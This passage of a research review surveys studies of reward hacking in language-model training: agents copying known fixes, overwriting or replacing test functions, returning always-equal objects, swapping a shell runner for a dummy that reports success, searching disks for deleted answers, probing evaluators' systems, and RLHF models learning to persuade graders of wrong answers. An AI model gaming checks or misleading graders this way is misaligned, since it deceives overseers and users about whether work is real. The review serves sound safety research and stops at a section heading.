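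The Qwen team's next paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), changed the reward and left the access alone. The team trained a model called Qwen-Turbo on software tasks with and without a monitor that read each attempt's commands and penalised suspicious ways of getting information. It then tested both versions on three benchmarks, with these average results:

| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
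|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hacking | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed and flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed and not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, but passes without a flagged shortcut rose by half. If the monitor's verdicts are right, an agent with a shell and file access can still hack very little, as long as training does not reward the hacks. However, the same monitor both penalised the hacks and counted them, so any trick it missed appears in the table as legitimate work. The team tried to limit this by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding new tricks to the monitor's list.

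The same paper also reports pass rates for attempts on the training tasks that included suspicious behaviour. Overall, 60.0% passed. Agents interfered with the evaluation software in 8.3% of attempts, and only 41.5% of those passed. They retrieved ready-made solutions in 4.3%, and 72.3% of those passed.

This comparison may make interfering with the evaluation software look like a worse strategy than it is, because agents probably resort to it on tasks they would otherwise fail. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so if only 20% of honest attempts at those tasks passed, it would still strongly favor interference that passed 41.5% of the time.

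### What finished agents do with access

Studies of finished models can show whether models with the same access behave alike and whether a given model hacks less when it has less access, but they cannot show what caused a model to learn to hack.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, used a separate language model to audit 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model had no information about which attempts had passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful attempts retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the version history in 9%.

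Cursor then hid the version history and blocked the internet, except for downloads of standard software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1). The score fell by only 14 points, which suggests that the agent could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself. It apparently looked up many answers because they were available, not because it was stuck. This supports the access view for behaviour at test time.

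But access did not affect every model equally. When Cursor made the same changes, the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7. Jain also notes that hacking attempts increased when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping.

Looking up a fix is not always cheating, either. Engineers often search the web for fixes, and Jain accepts that broad access may be part of some tests. Copying a published fix is much milder than disabling a test, so the 63% figure is not a rate of tampering.

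*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) measured agents' attempts to recover existing fixes in an environment where none could be found. It used 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui removed later changes from the version history, blocked internet access and let agents read files but not change them. Gui ran eight models three times on each task, with Opus 4.8 as a further baseline.

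Nearly all of the eight models made such attempts. They usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. Some looked for later changes in the version history, then searched its raw storage for deleted ones, and finally searched the rest of the disk. In one attempt, the model reasoned that benchmarks often use a copy of a project from an old date and that the copy might still contain the fix. The only two tasks with no attempts were easy: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list.

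Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The training reports from Alibaba and Xiaomi make that plausible, but Gui did not train any models to test it. Models could also have picked up the idea from text about benchmarks. Some of the searches Gui counted, such as listing installed libraries, can also be ordinary engineering.

Opus 4.8 did nothing in this study that Gui considers hacking, and Gui concludes that Anthropic has fixed the problem in recent Claude models. Cursor's audit of the same model, at its highest effort setting, is evidence against that conclusion. The blocked internet access in Gui's study cannot alone explain the different results, because Gui would have recorded failed attempts to use it. But Gui's agents only read and planned, and their tasks came from outside the public benchmarks. Either of these differences, or the wording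 of the prompts, could have changed the model's behavior.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) compared models more systematically by adding a mock file system to 21 text games. The files contained planted exploits, such as the answer to a puzzle or the source code of a buggy game. Twelve models played sequences of three games, and a sequence counted as hacked if the model used an exploit at least once. Average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 never opened the file with the answer, while Grok 4.1 Fast opened it in 56.3% of sequences.

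These hacks would have been impossible without the added files, so in that sense access caused all of them. But differences in hacking between models given the same files must come from the models. In further experiments on some of the games, models generally hacked more as the game got harder and less when the prompt forbade hacking, although they didn't stop entirely.

Models that could tamper usually did not. On average, they exploited the bug, a form of gaming, in 34.8% of sequences. In two-player games they could also secretly write into the opponent's instructions, the closest thing to tampering in the study, and they did so in 3.8%. These rates are only loosely comparable because the exploits came in different games. The count of opened answer files may be too high, because an agent exploring the folders could open one without knowing what was in it.

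The UK institute's evidence is broader but less informative about causes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The detailed figures come from cybersecurity tests, in which every model analysed tried to cheat at least sometimes. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test and probed the evaluation software for answers. A configuration mistake made one test impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

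AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of attempted cheating, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal. All of these tests require tools, so they don't show how models behave without them. AISI also counts any action outside the rules as cheating, which covers more than reward hacking.

### Access without useful information

Gerson and Aditya, working in the MATS programme, found that even a failed attempt to look at a file made a difference for o3, which suggests that access does more than reveal answers and weaknesses. They had o3 play a larger version of tic-tac-toe against a very strong opponent. The model had a shell and could exchange points for hints or cheat by interfering with the game.

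In some runs, o3 tried to read the opponent's source code and failed because the researchers had compiled it into a form it could not read. To measure the attempt's effect, they restarted the run 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it. o3 was more likely to cheat when restarted from just after the attempt, even though it had learned nothing useful about the game.

The result comes from only four runs, and GPT-5 did not show the effect. Gerson and Aditya do not claim to know the explanation. A model that has started exploring its environment may tend to keep exploring. Similarly, when Roth and colleagues let models remember earlier games, they found that a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

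Cheating also depended on how many points the models lost for taking a hint, which was the honest option. As that deduction rose, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and cheated more, although their access to the game's files stayed the same. A win earned 10 points and a loss took away 1, so an 11-point deduction for a single hint made winning no better than losing. With a deduction that large, the models almost never took a hint.

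### Blatant hacks without a shell

The boat-racing program shows that a blatant hack can require very little access. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for getting closer to the finish. The program circled a lagoon to hit the same three targets repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course while doing this, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

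The agent gamed the reward by circling to hit targets, using only the boat's controls and without tampering with the score or the game's code. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets changed which policy was best, so circling scored higher than finishing the race. Designers can avoid this by rewarding progress and subtracting the same amount when progress is lost, so that a full circle earns nothing. Anyone watching the boat could see that something had gone wrong, even without tampering, so access to files and tools cannot explain blatant hacking in general.

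Language models can tamper with tests without access to a shell. Qwen3-4B wrote a single answer to each programming problem and still learned to replace the function that tested its answers. *Steering RL Training* points out that a developer could easily create this loophole by loading the tests first and then running the model's code in the same program. The trained models also replaced the test function when the researchers gave it other names, so they had not just memorised one name.

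In that experiment, the grader itself let the model's answer change the tests. The access view would therefore be better if it focused on whether anything the model produces can alter its checker. This can happen through tools or when the grader runs untrusted code next to the tests.

Agents with a full set of tools often fall short in less blatant ways. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The paper measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. The 90th percentile of this difference grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the relationship was loose (R² = 0.21).

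The most flagrant case was a supposed compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent needed a shell to collect the results, but it did not change the tests, so this was also gaming.

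Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the difference came from features that worked separately but failed when combined, which looks more like unfinished work than cheating. Every agent had tools, so Zhao and colleagues cannot say how much access contributed. Their results suggest that longer tasks would widen the gap between visible and real success even if no agent tampered with a test.

The form of Qwen3-4B's hacks also depended on the setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses both a coding environment and a medical chat in which part of the reward was for sycophancy, and the model learned to hack in both. The same small model could therefore learn a blatant hack typical of RLVR or a subtle fault typical of RLHF. The two settings differed in their rewards as well as in the actions they allowed, so access was not the only difference.

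### Sealed and unsealed training

Blocking a route to hacking throughout training should stop a model from learning that route directly. Blocking it after training may only make the attempts fail, as they did in Gui's study. To find out whether access creates the tendency to hack or only determines what form it takes, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the same tests and for the same number of steps, but give only one copy access to the solutions and test files. The developer would then test both copies with and without that access.

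The possible results would mean different things:

- If only the copy trained with open files hacks when the files are open, access during training created the habit.
- If both copies hack about equally when the files are open, the tendency came from somewhere else and access merely let it show.
- If the copy trained with sealed files games the tests about as often as the other copy tampers, sealing changed the form of the hacking and not the amount.

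The Qwen3-4B experiment matches the first result on a small scale, because only the models trained with the loophole went on to exploit it. This is good evidence that the opportunity to hack during training can create the habit. However, Qwen3-4B hardly ever tried the exploit before training, so a model with more prior experience of cheating might use the loophole even if it was closed during training. Closing the loophole also fixed a fault in the checker, so the result is equally good evidence for the checker view.

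A larger experiment could separate the two views by keeping the tests identical and changing only whether the agent can reach them. It could also include a third version of the environment with open files and a penalty for misusing them, as in *The Verification Horizon*. Developers such as the Qwen team have already built environments of both kinds. The main missing measurement is how often an agent trained in one kind hacks in the other.

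## The view that the model already had the exploit and training selected it

On this view, models can already cheat before reinforcement learning begins, and it adds little that is new, mostly making an occasional behaviour common. Public code contains many skipped tests, hard-coded answers and programs that exit early, and a model trained to predict that code learns what tests are and how people get round them. Developers then often fine-tune the model on solutions written by other models, including some solutions that cheat. If this view is right, closing loopholes during reinforcement learning would help less.

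The view that the model already had the exploit is loosely true of all reinforcement learning, because training can only reward responses the policy has produced. The version worth testing is that the starting model already produces the complete exploit at a measurable rate. The alternative is that the exploit becomes possible only partway through the run, after training has changed the model.

### Tasks with no honest way to pass

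How far selection favours a hack depends on how often the model's other attempts pass. Suppose a model hacks in 0.09% of its attempts at every task, which was Qwen3-4B's average starting rate in the run_tests experiment. The middle column below shows the result of keeping only the attempts that passed, without any training. The last column gives the chance that a single hack in a group of 16 attempts is the only attempt to pass.

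| Honest pass rate | Hacks among passing attempts | Chance that a single hack is the only pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1% | 8% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

When only one sample in a GRPO group passes, it receives all of the group's positive advantage, so on a task the model cannot solve, training can reinforce only the hack. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* argues similarly that when science questions are graded only on the final answer, guessing and checking sometimes earns a reward, while giving up never does.

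Many experiments on hacking use hard tasks for this reason. The UK institute removed the problems that a stronger model could solve in one try, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* also trained on a filtered subset of 1,461 hard problems. These experiments may therefore show higher hack rates than the same loopholes would produce on a more ordinary mix of tasks.

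Released models show a similar pattern. In *EvilGenie*, models that solved more problems generally hacked less. The paper found no significant trend in hacking over time, but could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks as models improved.

Once a model has learned to hack, a problem's difficulty has less effect on whether it does so. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) trained models with the run_tests loophole and tested them on new problems. Under one training method, the models wrote their own test function in 90% to 99% of responses at every level of difficulty. The share of responses that passed only because of the hack was about 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest third, because the models' real solutions failed more often on hard problems. A hack that helps mainly on hard problems can therefore spread to easy ones.

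Deng and colleagues also found that starting with the easiest problems made hacking take over earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order puts the hard problems late in the run, when few correct answers compete with a hack the model has already found.

### Leaky tests and honest mistakes

If training selects behavior the starting model already has, a flawed test suite should mostly reward errors that model already makes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested this on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and a separate project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 more.

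Zhang trained pairs of models on the same 250 problems, with the same random seeds and settings. One model in each pair earned its reward by passing the original tests, and the other by passing the extra tests instead. Each run used GRPO for 400 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and there were five seeds for each kind of test. Zhang repeated the experiment with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from three families (Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.2). Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and thresholds before collecting the data.

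The original tests rewarded many programs that failed the extra tests. In the Qwen runs, these made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference too small to count as growth. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

Qwen models trained on the leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the stricter tests. But on 292 new problems, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). Both sets of models had improved on the starting model. Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap below 1.5 points as small, and the interval's upper limit was below 1.5 in all three model families.

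The leaks were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and noted which problems' tests accepted wrong programs. During training, wrong programs made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those problems and 2.1% on problems where the tests had accepted no wrong samples.

Zhang then looked for 11 recurring wrong outputs in fresh samples from the three starting models, keeping only programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Nine of the 11 wrong outputs were at least as common in this filtered set as after training. The leaky tests had selected mistakes that the models were already making.

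This supports only half of the view. The errors existed before training, but reinforcement learning did not increase their share of the rewarded programs. One reason is that right and wrong programs that pass earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favour the wrong ones within a group. Another is that the mistakes had little in common. On the problem with the most persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so there was no single trick that training could spread to other problems.

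Zhang scanned the accepted programs for signs of deliberate hacking and found none. Of the 2,821 false positives in the Qwen runs, Zhang judged 47.6% to be faulty programs and attributed most of the rest to other causes, such as errors in the extra tests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model finds a trick that disables the tests altogether.

Its other limits are the size of the models, the shortness of the tasks and the length of the runs. Zhang addressed run length with new 800-step runs in the DeepSeek and Llama families, using three seeds for each kind of test, and again found no growth. That result is fairly strong for DeepSeek, but the Llama test would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time.

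### Cheating in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* provides the best evidence that earlier training can determine whether a model hacks. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that anything passes. The researchers separately checked whether the model had actually solved the puzzle and kept that result out of the reward.

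They first trained eight open models, with up to eight billion parameters each, using reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed its test, including the roughly 1.2% (fewer than 200) that passed by cheating. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. Right after fine-tuning, the models still hacked close to 0% of the time, but several began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked without the fine-tuning, ended up hacking in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next word and in 85.0% under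 ordinary sampling.

In a control run, the researchers removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Since the loophole, reward and training method were the same in both runs, the difference in hacking must come from fewer than 200 examples.

Models fine-tuned on a larger share of hacks generally hacked more. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Qwen2.5-3B then reached a hack rate of about 19% with the lowest share and about 50% with the higher ones. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, but took longer when fewer of the solutions were hacks.

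The examples also influenced which hack the model used. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and changed the target in all of its hacks. Asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. On the same puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B concluded that no solution existed and replaced the test, although 83 − 96/6 − 10 equals 57. Even when a task has an honest solution, a hack can therefore be the only way for a model to earn a reward if it cannot find that solution.

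Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked even after fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, and two models learned to hack without being trained on them. *Countdown-Code* gives no precise starting rate for the tricks those two learned, so the tricks could have been rare habits from pretraining or could have first appeared during reinforcement learning.

Contaminated examples could still matter a great deal for models trained on the output of other models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also found that exploits can pass from a teacher model to its students through fine-tuning. But this route does not explain the behavior of R1-Zero, which skipped fine-tuning and still had the highest exploit rate in the benchmark for agents with tools. Any habit it had before reinforcement learning must have come from pretraining.

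### Giving the model the knowledge first

Some researchers deliberately teach the model about exploits. The best-known case is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which the UK institute later replicated with open models. The researchers used coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. They told the model about the available hacks either by describing them in the prompt or by fine-tuning it beforehand on synthetic documents about them. The documents stand in for what a model might learn from ordinary training text.

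The models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. They then behaved badly in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code meant for safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

The design shows what happens when a model that knows about a hack trains where the hack is rewarded. It can't show whether a model would have had that knowledge anyway, because the researchers supplied it. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the hacks without documents or prompts. If so, a model's general knowledge of code does not always lead it to a particular exploit, even when the exploit would be rewarded. However, Anthropic had already reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked up special-casing (writing the expected values into a program) during its normal training.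 The two reports could both be right, because special-casing is much simpler than attacking the software that runs the tests.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without the documents and hints, so neither model was told that any hacks existed. They used a varied set of hackable coding environments and no KL penalty. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. They overwrote tests, returned expected outputs they had read from files, and wrote objects that compare as equal to anything. gpt-oss-120b often stated its intention with a phrase such as "let's cheat".

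The UK institute had also trained gpt-oss-120b without a KL penalty, after fine-tuning it on documents about the loopholes, and the model did not learn to hack. In Yudelson and Ivanov's study, it learned to hack without being told about the loopholes. The two studies differed in their tasks and settings, and Yudelson and Ivanov also ordered their environments to encourage exploration. Still, the comparison suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the reason the model didn't hack in the UK runs.

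Differences between models fit the selection view better. Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack than gpt-oss-120b, was less successful at learning to hack, and never found a hack in one of the environments. Yudelson and Ivanov also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, which could explain some of the gap.

Both models had been through reinforcement learning before these experiments, so they may have learned to cheat then. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using mainly Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which had no prior reinforcement learning for reasoning. These models could still have learned to cheat during pretraining or fine-tuning.

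### Games without task training

If a model cheats at an unfamiliar game without any training on it, it must already have had the tendency to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports such cheating in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles that DeepMind published in 2017. In some of the puzzles, the observed score differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, all of which had finished their general training but had not been trained on the puzzles.

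In one puzzle, a short path crosses a forbidden tile, and the observed score includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini's observed score was 28.09 and its hidden score was 13.39. In another puzzle, based on the boat race, the model kept stepping on and off the same tile instead of completing laps.

These results are weak evidence of reward hacking. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal or the reward, so the models had little way of knowing what to exploit. All four took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like ignoring the supervisor than taking advantage of its absence. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini's looping earned an observed score of only 9.43, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B completed laps and earned 24.07. Telling the other Qwen version to complete laps raised its hidden score from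 −9.06 to 21.96, so it had failed partly because it didn't know the task.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on some of the puzzles. Before training, these models scored near the minimum and showed no gap between observed and hidden scores. After training on the boat race, the two larger models went in loops, which earned an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning produced the gap. But the starting models could barely play, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that they had no tendency to exploit the score. The trained models found the looping strategy almost immediately and never tried a full lap, so training again rewarded the first strategy that worked.

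Roth and colleagues provide a better test, because the models in their games could find a file containing the answer. In sequences of ten Wordle games, models often won and lost several games before they first used the file. The models' weights did not change during play, so they must have found the exploit through a general ability to explore. A model may therefore start training with the skill to find hacks rather than with any particular hack.

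### Telling selection from learning

An exploit already present in the starting model becomes common only if training rewards it. Qwen3-4B's hack rate went from 0.09% to 79% after training with the run_tests loophole open, and to about 0% with it closed. The prior habit was identical in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, the loophole was always open and the prior habit made the difference, so a complete explanation has to include both the prior habit and the reward.

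The same requirement limits how much of the late 2024 change this view can explain. Earlier models were also pretrained on plenty of code with skipped tests, but the ratings used to train them seldom rewarded skipping one. Unless starting models had become much more inclined to cheat, something else must have led training to reward cheating.

If training only selects exploits the model already had, developers can find the dangerous ones by sampling the starting model and prevent many of them by cleaning the fine-tuning data. If training also creates new exploits, a model that showed none when sampled and was fine-tuned on clean data could still learn to hack later in the run.

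To separate the two, researchers need to sample the starting model many times on the training tasks, with the same prompt, tools and checker, and look for the exact exploits that the trained model uses. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a hack rate of 0.0% before reinforcement learning and 49.8% after it, but the 0.0% doesn't rule out rare hacks in the starting model. A model that hacked at Qwen3-4B's starting rate would show no hacks in 1,000 responses about 41% of the time. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems, or about a million in all. If a sample that large contained no hacks, the average rate would very probably be below three in a million.

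The overall rate does not fully explain which behavior training selects. In one of their environments, the prompt showed example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. When the starting model's programs did this, they were usually faulty attempts at a real solution and rarely hard-coded the example answers. Yet hard-coding came to dominate during training. Faulty attempts tend to differ from one problem to the next, while hard-coding is a single method that works on all of them. That would also explain why Zhang's honest mistakes did not spread.

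Deng and colleagues built a simulator that takes the starting model's behaviour on each problem and applies rules for how a reward on one problem affects the others. They learned these rules from ten runs of a smaller model. The simulator's predictions of when hacking would take over were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same training set-up. In this setting, the starting behaviour and the way it spreads are enough to predict most of the timing. But the simulator sorts responses only into correct answers, hacks and everything else, so it cannot show a new kind of hack replacing an old one.

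Model families also differ in how readily learning some exploits leads them to use others. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. The gpt-oss models hacked significantly more on the new exploits, while the Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked them to hack. Two models that start with the same rate of hacking could therefore respond very differently to the same training.

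The main evidence that the model learned the exploit during training comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, which followed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model through training on incomplete tests. The model first became better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at describing ways to exploit them. Hacking became frequent only after that, and by the end it appeared in nearly 65% of responses. The share of programs that passed the full tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

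On a sorting task, the model sorted the list at training step 20. At step 40 it returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and treated this as a correct answer. By step 140 it gave the same answer while stating that this did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. When the researchers blocked some exploits, the model switched to the ones that still worked.

This looks like more than a change in how often the model used a fixed trick. Zhang objects that rising scores on such measures do not separate learning from selection, because selecting responses that already involved reasoning about the tests would also raise them. To rule out selection, studies would need to sample the starting model on the same tasks. Zhang also notes that in *From Rebound to Remedy*, the internal directions that represent the relevant concepts barely changed during reinforcement learning (their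 cosine similarity stayed at 0.99 or above). This suggests the model had the concepts before reinforcement learning, but not that it was already using them to cheat.

The strongest candidate for an exploit that training created rather than selected comes from Yudelson and Ivanov. They designed one environment with many different kinds of test so that no single hack would work on every task. gpt-oss-120b got around this by replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. Each step uses ordinary commands, but the starting model may have been very unlikely to combine them this way. OpenAI has released the original model, so the researchers could check by running it many times in the same environment and counting how often it tries the replacement.

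## Whether human graders were harder to fool or were fooled less visibly

Human raters probably reject blatant hacks, because they see the whole response and don't all make the same mistakes, but there is much less reason to think that they accept fewer wrong answers than programs do. People who compare RLHF with RLVR usually assume that human judgement, though noisy, resisted hacking better than programs do, and they take the mild faults of RLHF models as evidence that raters were hard to fool. Raters may instead have accepted just as many bad responses, of a kind that didn't look like cheating.

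### Frequency, blatancy and detectability

Discussions of reward hacking often run together three properties:

- Frequency is how often the grader accepts a wrong or dishonest response.
- Blatancy is how obviously the response looks like cheating to someone who reads it and knows the task.
- Detectability is how easily someone outside the training run can find the problem.

Whether a hack is detected depends on what people check, not just on how blatant it is. Nobody will detect a deleted test if nobody reads the transcripts, but anyone with an answer key can immediately detect a less blatant hack, such as a wrong answer with a persuasive argument.

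How blatant reward hacking looks depends heavily on who does the grading, because training removes whatever the grader notices and penalises. Suppose a coding model faces a task it cannot solve. It can delete the test or write a program that looks right but is wrong. A test suite accepts the deletion every time and the wrong program one time in ten. A human reviewer never accepts the deletion but accepts the wrong program half the time. Training against the test suite makes deletion common, because deletion earns an average reward of 1 and the wrong program earns 0.1. Training against the reviewer makes the wrong program common, because it earns 0.5 and deletion earns 0. The model trained against the reviewer looks far better behaved, although the reviewer is five times as likely as the tests to accept a wrong program.

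The subtlety of RLHF's faults therefore says little about how often people were fooled. To find that out, researchers need tasks with known answers.

### How training made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). Each model had seven billion parameters. For the question task, the researchers trained against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such answers and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies.

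People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The researchers hired 35 readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. The students could also run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
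|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. On the questions, the readers accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training.

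The graders who worked from passages had little chance to check, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Finishing one in three minutes means reading more than 1,200 words a minute. The students judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) but made more mistakes on it.

Nothing in the trained models' outputs looked like cheating. The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but after training its inventions were more plausible and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programs used fewer helper functions and had more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that a student wrote for it but only 26.8% of the real ones.

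The programming result came from training on an automated substitute for human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because a pilot study showed that people mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with a human evaluator's at 0.59, almost as well as another evaluator's did (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

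These numbers are evidence against the idea that human judgement is holistic. The students could read the whole program, but on hard problems with a time limit they graded much like a very small test suite. The automated checker that supplied the reward in this run also had the same large gaps every time, yet the run produced subtle errors, so a weak checker doesn't always lead to blatant hacks.

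### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and concluded that its training was too unrealistic to represent ordinary RLHF. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. When the researchers repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

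They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the model or the prompt as well as on the shortened passages.

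Chandna and colleagues retested only the questions with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. By their account, the original researchers replied that limited information is part of how people really evaluate models.

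This criticism doesn't affect the human measurements, because real people did accept those wrong answers. But the policy usually had no way to determine the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so the policy had little chance of raising its reward by answering more accurately. Coding models learn to tamper with tests under much the same condition. Training then reinforces whatever else raises the reward, which is persuasion if the grader can be persuaded and tampering if the tests are unprotected. The study is good evidence that people can be fooled often without noticing, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF causes this.

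### Most RLHF trains against a copy of the raters

Variation between human raters protects against reward hacking only if it affects the rewards a policy receives during training, and in most RLHF those rewards come from a fixed reward model. Fitting that model to the raters' choices averages out much of their disagreement but keeps whatever biases they share.

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model was trained on comparisons made by an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with their order randomised. The researchers averaged the four scores and kept only pairs with a clear winner. This reduces random variation and any preference for the response shown first. The researchers also balanced response length separately, but any other consistent preference of DeepSeek-V3's would remain in the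 data.

DeepSeek's choice of rewards contradicts the assumption that learned judgement is harder to hack than rules. DeepSeek used rules for mathematics, code and logic because it had observed that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It also said that retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. Its helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1 itself, so DeepSeek was not comparing its rules with a small or careless alternative.

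This judgement comes from a developer that has used both kinds of reward, and it agrees with the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. But DeepSeek did not publish hack rates for the two on the same problems. Its rules also compared final answers with known ones, which leaves fewer openings for hacking than running an agent's code next to the tests.

### The flattering GPT-4o

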